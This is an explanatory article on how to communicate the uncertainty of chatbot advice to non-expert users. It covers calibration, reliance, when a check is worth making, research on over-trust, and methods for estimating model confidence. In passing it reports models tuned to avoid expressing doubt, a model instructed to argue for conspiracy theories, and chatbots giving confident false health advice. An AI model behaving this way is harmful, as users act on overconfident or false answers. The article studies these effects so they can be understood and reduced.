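# Telling non-expert users how uncertain AI recommendations are

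## What does it mean for an AI recommendation to be uncertain?

An AI recommendation is a statement from an AI system about what is true or what to do, which a person may act on. Chatbots now give recommendations on health, money, law and work. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and write answers a piece at a time. Some of these answers are wrong. A recommendation is uncertain when it has some chance of being wrong, and the people who most need the advice usually find it hard to judge how large that chance is.

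A hypothetical housing charity builds an advice chatbot on a model it rents from an AI company. A tenant who has received an eviction notice asks the chatbot how long she has to challenge the notice. The chatbot replies that she has 14 days from the date on it.

### Provider, operator, end user

The AI company is the provider, which develops the model and offers it to others. The charity is the operator, which builds a service on that model. The tenant is the end user, who reads the answer and may act on it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, draws nearly the same distinctions. It defines operators as the companies and individuals who access the model through a programming interface, and who take responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms by accepting the usage policies. It adds that operators often do not monitor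 conversations as they happen, and that users may not see the operator's instructions to the model. So probably nobody at the charity reads "14 days" before the tenant does. She also cannot tell whether the charity instructed the chatbot to keep its answers short.

EU law uses the words differently. In the AI Act definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, while "operator" covers everyone in the supply chain, including providers and importers. The charity could also count as a "downstream provider", because it integrates another company's model into its own system.

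### Why the answer might be wrong

An AI recommendation may be uncertain because the law is unsettled or because the outcome is open to chance. For example, courts may disagree about whether a tenant's deadline to challenge a notice runs from when the landlord posts it or when the tenant receives it. Or judges may be allowed to accept a late challenge, but nobody can predict whether a particular judge will.

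Or the model may lack the information. The legislature may have changed the deadline after the provider trained the model, or the training data may have included little text about her region, leading the model to give a neighbouring region's deadline.

It may also lack facts about her. She has not said what kind of tenancy she has or when the notice arrived, and the deadline could depend on either.

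Finally, the advice may rest on a value judgement. If the chatbot recommends settling with the landlord rather than fighting in court, that is good advice only for someone who cares more about leaving quickly and quietly than about keeping the flat, and no legal database records which the user prefers.

Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) describe aleatory uncertainty as what we can't know, because the world is partly random, and epistemic uncertainty as what we don't know but in principle could. Before a coin is tossed, the uncertainty about how it will land is aleatory. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no further training data would let a language model do better than 50% on heads. Once the coin has landed under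 someone's hand, the probability of heads is still one half, but the uncertainty is now epistemic, because anyone can find out the result by lifting the hand.

That split does not cover the tenant's case very well. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is too simple for chatbots in general, and they add "underspecification" for what the user has left out of the question. A chatbot can reduce this kind of uncertainty by asking, so a doubt that looked irreducible at first may be gone once the user answers. They also show that researchers disagree about what the two older terms mean. For example, a learner may have narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum by one definition, because the two candidates disagree completely, but close to zero by another, because only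 two candidates remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates barely distinguish them.

Neither type of uncertainty covers value judgements, although van der Bles and colleagues mention an older scheme from climate modelling that includes uncertainty about the values people assign to outcomes.

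The labels matter less to the tenant than what would remove the doubt. If the courts disagree, probably nothing will before her deadline. If the model lacks legal information, a current legal source would provide it. If facts about her case are missing, one more question from the chatbot would get them. Only she can decide how much she wants to stay.

An AI's answer, such as "You have 14 days from the date on the notice", reads the same whether it comes from a settled statute or from the wrong region's rules. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that language models appear reluctant to express uncertainty. One possible reason is that providers tune them towards the answers people prefer, and people tend to rate answers lower when they contain doubts. People without expertise are also worse at judging the expertise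 of others, so they may rely on surface features such as the length of an answer.

The stated source of uncertainty affects how much people rely on a prediction. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) gave 240 people AI predictions of health insurance costs. People relied less on the predictions when told they were uncertain, and the drop was larger when the stated source was randomness in the data than when it was gaps in the model's knowledge. Lower reliance is an improvement only when the prediction is wrong.

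### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a model or person assigns to an answer being right. It can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a system is well calibrated, about 75 in 100 of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right. Discrimination, which psychologists call "sensitivity", is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Suppose three versions of the charity's chatbot answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

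| Version | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Sorted | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Flat | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Inflated | 99% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Inflated | 85% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Sorted and Flat are both perfectly calibrated, but Flat attaches 70% to every answer, so the tenant can't use the number to judge whether her own answer is among the 70 in 100 that are right or the 30 that are wrong. Inflated separates safer answers from riskier ones exactly as well as Sorted does, but every number it gives is too high.

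The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means random ranking. With ties counted as half, Sorted and Inflated both score about 0.74, and Flat scores 0.5.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of expected calibration error, a standard measure that averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In its example, a model is right half the time. An estimator that assigns 50% confidence to every answer has an error of zero, the same as a perfect estimator. An estimator that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one has an error of 0.25, although anyone who trusted only the answers above 50% would never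 accept a wrong one. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a system's confidence will help people make decisions.

### Accepting and rejecting

Confidence matters to the tenant because of what she does next. The answer is right or wrong, and she accepts it or rejects it.

| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
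| **The answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Reliance is behaviour, while trust is an attitude, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses in a review of 22 experiments. The two can differ. The tenant may think little of chatbots and still act on this one's answer because the advice line is closed until Monday. Over-trust is the corresponding error in belief, where she thinks the system is right more often than it is.

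A known weakness of the table is that it ignores what she would have decided without the chatbot. Suppose the true limit is seven days, but a friend has already told her it is 14, and the chatbot gives the same answer. She is placed in the over-reliance cell even though the chatbot changed nothing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also objects that a record of acceptances cannot separate reliance from prior agreement. Researchers therefore tend to ask people for their own decision before the advice and again after it, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis. This method suits people who have an initial opinion, but someone who has never seen an eviction notice may not have one, and in that case the original table describes her well enough.

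Over-reliance and under-reliance are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), on a chatbot for community health workers in India, treats over-reliance as worse. A health worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This argument holds only when the user has something to fall back on. If the chatbot correctly says seven days and the tenant ignores it and does nothing, she loses the flat just as surely as if she had acted on a wrong answer.

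### When a check is worth making

Accepting and rejecting are not her only options, because she can also check. She might ring a housing adviser or look the rule up on the court's website. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss she suffers if she acts on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. If she acts without checking, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. Checking pays when

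(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Meteorologists have used a rule of this form since the 1950s. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, states the rule for weather, which is that people should prepare for bad weather whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being caught unprepared. For AI recommendations, a wrong answer takes the place of bad weather.

Suppose the chatbot is right on nine in ten questions about deadlines. A missed deadline would cost the tenant £5,000 in moving expenses, a new deposit and higher rent, while calling an adviser would take an hour that she values at £20. Her expected loss without checking is 0.1 × £5,000, or £500, so she should call. Now suppose she asks which day the council collects recycling, and the chatbot is again right nine times in ten. A mistake would cause annoyance equivalent to perhaps £2, and looking up the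 day would take effort she values at £1. Her expected loss without checking is only 20p, so she should rely on the chatbot's answer.

Equivalently, the rule is that an unchecked answer is good enough once *p* reaches 1 − *c*/*L*. That threshold is 50% for the recycling and 99.6% for the eviction notice, and 99.6% is a very demanding standard for any source of advice. Subramani and colleagues use the same idea when they require 90% confidence before trusting an agent that trades shares and 50% before trusting a summary for a course project. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's design guidebook, gives the example of an estimated arrival time that is good enough for the daily commute but may need cross-checking by someone with a flight to catch.

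The rule also lets us calculate what the faults in the first table cost users. Suppose 100 tenants each ask one of those questions, a wrong answer costs £100, and a check costs £20. Sorted, Flat and Inflated all give the same answers, but their users' costs differ. Users of Sorted act on the 90% answers and check the 50% ones. They spend £1,000 on checks and lose £500 to the five errors they don't catch, for a total of £1,500. Users of Flat check everything, which costs £2,000. Users of Inflated check nothing, because the expected loss appears to be only £15 even at 85%, and their errors cost them £3,000.

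The tenant therefore needs the uncertainty as well as the answer. She knows roughly how bad losing the flat would be and how much she values the hour she would spend on the phone. But she does not know *p*, and the answer "14 days" does not include it. The provider and the operator can supply it more easily, because models can partly estimate their own accuracy and the companies can test them.

The formula assumes that the check catches every error. If an adviser would catch only six errors in ten, the left side shrinks to 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is still £300 for the eviction notice. A phone call can't reveal how a judge will use her discretion. If the doubt comes from missing facts, the simplest check may be for the chatbot to ask when the notice arrived. If the advice depends on a value judgement, *p* has no clear meaning until the tenant says what she wants.

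People may already do this calculation roughly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, often without noticing, so over-reliance depends on the stakes and on how hard the answer is to verify. But someone who weighs effort and stakes sensibly can still decide badly if they start from the wrong *p*.

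In the extreme case, a user expects perfect information and treats *p* as 1. The left side of the rule is then zero whatever the value of *L*, so no check that costs anything seems worth making, and the user checks advice about an eviction notice no more carefully than advice about recycling. Experiments find that people over-trust AI answers, and even an estimate below 1 can be high enough to stop them making a worthwhile check. A tenant who puts the chatbot's chance of being right at 99.7% when it is actually 90% calculates her expected loss as £15 and does not make the £20 call.

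## Do people over-trust AI answers, and why?

In most experiments, people over-trust AI answers. They overestimate how often a chatbot is right, and they are poor at spotting its wrong answers. But an older line of research found that people trusted machines too little, sometimes in the same experiments where they expected too much of them. An explanation of over-trust has to account for both findings.

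### People's confidence and the model's own

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers measured from the model's internal probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a model computes a probability for each of the letters A to D before it prints one, and the researchers used the probability of the chosen letter. On short trivia questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

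They then measured two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is how much further people's confidence is from the model's actual accuracy than the model's own confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers, shown with the models' default explanations. The models, all old by now, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for exam questions and GPT-4o for trivia. Their internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People reading the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. They were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they rated the answers too highly. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who considered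 themselves knowledgeable about the topic did about as well as everyone else, with calibration errors of 0.289 and 0.292. Both groups missed the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

The calibration result depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Someone who had learnt from daily use that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on these questions, even if their view of chatbots in general was accurate. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way. Participants could barely rank answers by how likely they were to be right, which a user can do even while overrating all of them.

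In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. The 179 participants became less confident with each step down in stated certainty. They were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, and after short ones than the bare statement, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the bare ones, which is not a reliable difference.

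Steyvers and colleagues then estimated, from their existing data, what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In those trials, both gaps narrowed.

The participants' own answers did not improve, though. After seeing the model's answer to an exam question, they gave the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. So matched wording helped people recognise an unreliable answer but not find a better one. A tenant who learns that "14 days" is unreliable can ring a housing adviser, but the participants had no similar source of help.

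### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Before people decide what to answer, they decide whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. People rarely write about such details, so a model that has learned mostly from text tends to invent them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

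In Study 1a, half the participants could put each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so from Study 1b onwards the researchers showed wrong answers they had recorded earlier. In Study 2, the researchers asked participants how confident they were and paid some of them for accuracy. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, the researchers dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the payment rule each time. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

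| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They also got fewer questions right, which means that some people who would have reached the right answer alone gave a wrong one instead.

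The confidence ratings in Study 2 are the clearest evidence of over-trust. Unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. Those with access to AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average but got 10% right.

Payment helped somewhat. In Study 3, people who stood to gain or lose money consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they were right more often. Both groups had the same recorded advice, so the improvement must have come from the people. Some evidently could do better but didn't bother when nothing was at stake. This fits the idea that people weigh effort against stakes, but the improvement was small. Under the payment rule, the rates in Study 3 imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people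 without AI and about 36 cents for people with it. Ten cents is a tiny stake, and the researchers don't know whether a larger one would close the gap.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong, since the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had a decent reason to accept the answer, and would have had a better one with a newer model. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on five of the six questions but all failed on the other, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

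The design isolates the effect of wrong answers. When the advice led people to give up an "I don't know" answer, they nearly always replaced it with a wrong one, whereas with a mixture of right and wrong advice they might have replaced it with a correct one. The experiments therefore show that most people accept a wrong answer from an AI and become more confident because of it, even when they can easily decline to answer.

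These studies cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. They also cannot show under-reliance, since there was hardly any right advice to reject, or whether people are worse off with an AI overall. Across the unpaid conditions of Studies 2 to 4, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. If they would have got 90% right with right advice, an AI that was right on only about 23% of these questions would have left them with as many right answers as they managed alone, but with many more wrong answers in place of blanks. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right.

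### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used a more natural mixture of good and bad advice in medicine, where mistakes can hurt people. They took 150 questions from patients on an online health forum where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public, using 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 replies from doctors.

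In the first experiment, people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, the same as guessing. In the second, they judged the answers without being told the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
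| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants in the second experiment did not know that any particular answer came from an AI, although the paper's title describes the result as over-trust in AI. Their ratings mainly show that people without medical training cannot tell from the text which advice is poor. The "judged valid" figures convert to an AUROC of about 0.54 for telling the model's better answers from its worse ones, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with exam questions and trivia.

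Labelling the source in the third experiment mostly made little difference. Where it did matter, people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. So a preference for machines can't explain these results.

The study has other limitations. Its "low accuracy" category included answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than wrong. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully. The doctors' replies were also an imperfect standard of comparison, since physicians who graded them and the AI answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy.

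### Length, fluency and tone

Readers who can't judge an answer's content have to go by something else. Steyvers and colleagues found that length was one cue, and ease of reading may be another. Participants in the second medical experiment said they understood even the low-accuracy AI answers better than the doctors' replies (4.48 out of 5 against 3.97), although the two did not differ reliably in word count or on a standard readability formula. The formula counts words and syllables, so it misses things a reader notices, such as the misspellings and broken sentences in replies that some doctors typed in a hurry. The model wrote clean prose whether or not it was right.

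Fluent prose may therefore make a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, more believable. A reader who judges an answer by its writing could find a fluent chatbot that hallucinates as believable as a terse one that does not.

When a person explains something fluently, that is some evidence that they understand it. Someone who has never studied housing law will usually hesitate or contradict themselves when they try to explain it. A language model can write fluently about anything, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge, but readers may still rely on it. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that a model's wrong answers come with confident explanations partly because the model first generates an answer and then the text most likely to follow it, which is text that supports the answer.

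There is more direct evidence about conversational tone. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The replies were either highly conversational or less so, and people found the highly conversational ones more credible, according to McVerry's report for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The researchers' explanation is that people normally trust machines a little less because they expect them to lack intuition and a human touch, and that a chatty reply to their own question reduces this distrust.

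The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to verify the answer, and some had to press the button before they could go on. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

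Clicking to verify may not fully explain the doubt in that last result, because people who choose to verify may already have had doubts. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives some support to this reading. In the study, people had fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot, and whether they used them depended mainly on the person. Some users always checked and others never did. People agreed more with the chatbot's incorrect answers when its manner was warm.

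On balance, the evidence indicates that a human manner makes people less wary of a chatbot's answers, but not every experiment agrees. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help with it, and those with the polite chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different traits, and a designer can vary one without the others, so it is too simple to say that friendly chatbots cause over-trust.

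People's trust in AI may also depend more on how a conversation felt than on whether it was accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Participants whose model argued for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative and came away trusting AI more than those whose model had debunked it.

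### The belief that machines do not err

These cues all come from the particular answer, but people may also start with a high *p* before they read it, because they believe that machines don't make mistakes.

Psychologists studied this belief long before chatbots, in work on automated aids for soldiers, pilots and machine operators. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) started from a puzzle in that work: people often under-use automated aids, but also often rely on them too much. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, by the same group, reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for targets in images with help from a machine or another person. The students said they favoured the machine, but during the task they relied most on themselves and were more likely to ignore the machine's help than the person's.

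The researchers attributed the mismatch to a schema, or set of expectations, that they called "perfect automation." People expect a machine to be perfect, so when it makes a mistake, their trust in it drops sharply. A human helper's mistake changes their trust little because they already expect people to make mistakes.

Whether participants had seen an algorithm make mistakes can explain why two well-known results on algorithms seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on forecasts made by either a statistical algorithm or a human. People who had watched the algorithm forecast and make errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought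 it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants in Logg's experiments generally had no record of the algorithm's mistakes in front of them, whereas Dietvorst's experiments were designed to test the effect of seeing such mistakes. *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (2024) describes work by Colombatto and Fleming (2023), who also found people more willing to accept advice from AI systems than from humans.

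A small calculation shows how one belief can produce both reactions. Suppose the housing charity's chatbot is right nine times in ten. A user is 90% sure that it never errs, and allows a 10% chance that it is a poor product that is right only 60% of the time. Her estimate of *p* is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Then she catches it in a mistake. That rules out a chatbot that never errs and leaves only the poor product, so her estimate drops to 60%. Her reasoning was sound, but because she had assumed the chatbot was either flawless or poor, a single error took her from trusting it too much to trusting it far too little. A user who expects occasional mistakes, as if he had already seen 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, starts at 90%, and one more mistake lowers his estimate to 18 out of 21, or about 86%.

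Both of the first user's estimates cost her money. Suppose a check costs £20. Before the mistake, she asks a question where a wrong answer would cost her £300. She estimates her expected loss at £12, so she doesn't check, although it is really £30. After the mistake, she asks a question where a wrong answer would cost her £100. She now estimates her expected loss at £40, so she pays for a check, although it is really £10. The second user correctly checks in the first case and not in the second.

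Trust collapses only if the user sees the mistake. People in a detection task or a forecasting experiment soon learn the correct answer, but a chatbot's user may never learn it. The tenant who relies on "14 days" may find out only when the court turns her away, and somebody who takes a useless supplement on a chatbot's advice may well get better anyway and credit the supplement. Chatbot users can therefore keep over-trusting for a long time. This is probably why recent experiments with chatbots mostly find over-trust, while the older work on automated aids found so much rejection. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* summarises the older finding that users tend to disregard imperfect aids, even when the advice might help them.

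How much people trust an AI also depends on the subject. People looking for a target in an image can use their own eyes, and may reasonably prefer to, but people with no view on a question have less to weigh against the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who do have a view usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. In their own study, participants moved much further towards an AI's advice, on questions that few of them could answer.

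It is unclear how many chatbot users expect perfection. Researchers inferred the schema to explain how people behaved with much simpler machines, and most people have now heard that chatbots make things up. Knowing this may not help them much when they judge a particular answer. The unpaid participants who rated their confidence at 75.9 had not assumed that the AI was infallible, but they were still far too sure.

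### Do better models solve the problem?

Over-trust can fall even if users' trust stays the same, because models can become more accurate. Users who expect 85% of answers to be right over-trust a model that is right 55% of the time and under-trust one that is right 95% of the time. Many people who trusted GPT-3.5 too much would be justified in trusting a current model just as much, at least on everyday questions.

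However, the remaining errors become harder to catch. In the medical experiment, readers rejected about 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Suppose they read 1,000 answers and keep rejecting at those rates while the model improves.

| | 440 poor answers in 1,000 | 20 poor answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor answers rejected** | 57 | 3 |
| **Good answers rejected** | 28 | 49 |
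| **Share of rejections that were deserved** | 67% | 5% |
| **Poor answers accepted** | 383 | 17 |

When readers suspect an answer from the weaker model is poor, they are right two times in three, but with the better model they are wrong about 19 times in 20, so a sensible reader would learn to ignore such suspicions. Even so, the number of poor answers that readers miss falls from 383 to 17. On these figures, better models make people safer even though people become worse at noticing mistakes.

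That gain depends on people asking the same sorts of questions as before. If they begin to use the chatbot for decisions they used to take to a doctor or a solicitor, each remaining error may do more damage. The tenant's threshold for acting without a check was 99.6%. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, her expected loss from acting without a check is still £100. A call to check costs £20, so she should make it, but the chatbot's record will make the call seem unnecessary.

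A user's own experience with a chatbot will also mislead her into trusting it too much. If she asks 20 questions of a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, she has a two-in-three chance of getting no wrong answers, so she may never see an error even if she would recognise every one. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the chance is about one in eight. With a more accurate chatbot, her belief that machines are perfect therefore has more time to strengthen, and if Dzindolet and colleagues are right, the first error she notices will shock her more.

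The remaining errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three newer models, and all three failed on the same film question, which the researchers describe as the hardest. If models improve first on what people write about most, their remaining mistakes will mostly be on obscure topics, such as one region's rule on one kind of tenancy, where users are least likely to notice them. In that case, a user who has received twenty right answers about recycling days and rent receipts still has little reason to trust an answer about an eviction deadline.

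## Can a model tell how likely it is to be right?

A model can tell, to some extent, how likely it is to be right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. A developer can estimate *p* by reading the probabilities the model gives to its next words, by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by asking the model how sure it is.

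### Reading the word probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose the housing charity's chatbot writes "You have 14 days" and gives those four tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. Their product, 0.51, is the probability of that exact sentence. Longer sentences have smaller products, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean:

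confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For the four tokens this gives 0.84. But the tenant only cares about "14", which had a probability of 0.60. The overall figure is higher because the words around it were easy to predict.

This method takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But commercial providers usually hide them (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*), so the charity probably can't use the method on a model it rents. Another problem is that the probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. If the model could equally well write "14 days", "two weeks" or "a fortnight", each phrase gets only part of the probability, so the model looks unsure even though all three mean the same thing.

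Training can also distort the figures. Providers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after the first stage and less so after the second. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also notes that the second stage tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

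### Asking several times

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the charity asks the model the tenant's question ten times and groups the answers by meaning.

| Meaning | Wordings | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | "14 days" (3), "two weeks" (2), "a fortnight" (1) | 6 |
| 7 days | "7 days" (2), "one week" (1) | 3 |
| 28 days | "28 days" (1) | 1 |

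The confidence in "14 days" is the share of samples in its group, which is 60%. Without grouping, the most common wording would have a confidence of only 30%. A second model usually groups the answers by judging whether they contradict each other.

Ten samples give only a rough figure. If the model's long-run share for "14 days" is 60%, a batch of ten will contain between four and eight such answers about 90% of the time. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the charity has to pay for ten answers and the comparisons between them instead of one answer.

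Sampling fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Sampling would catch that error because the answers disagree. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number. A model that has learnt a neighbouring region's eviction deadline could likewise give that deadline every time.

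### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method that works on any model is to ask it to rate its confidence along with its answer. Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested how informative such ratings are in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium thousands of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and had the models rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

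The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of an ideal observer who had the same evidence, so a score of 1 means the ratings reflected all of that evidence. They did not rely on AUROC, because it tends to rise when a model simply gets better at the task. Every score was above 0.5 and below 1. On some tasks, Mistral Medium used essentially two points of the five-point scale, which gives a user little information. When the prompt warned that one of the two answers would be risky, all three models shifted away from it.

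Tao and colleagues compared the methods on the same questions. These are their results for 1,000 short factual questions from a set called PopQA.

| Method | GPT-5-mini, calibration error | GPT-5-mini, AUROC | gpt-oss-120b, calibration error | gpt-oss-120b, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | – | – | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Probability of "true" | – | – | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
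| Stated number | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Hedges, no instruction | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

For both models, agreement among samples had the lowest calibration error on this set and on the two others in the study. No method was always best at discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues had good results with GPT-4o when they gave the model its own answer and read the probability it assigned to "true", but the same method performed close to chance with gpt-oss-120b.

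All the methods did poorly on SimpleQA, a harder set on which GPT-5-mini gets only about 20% right. No method had a calibration error below 0.26. That is a serious weakness, since users most need the warning on hard questions.

### Long advice

Most of these tests use questions with one short answer, but the tenant's chatbot might write 20 sentences about the deadline, the form, the fee and whether she should keep paying rent. If the advice contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Telling her "60%" would not help much, because she needs to know which claim to check, and a wrong deadline would hurt her far more than a wrong fee.

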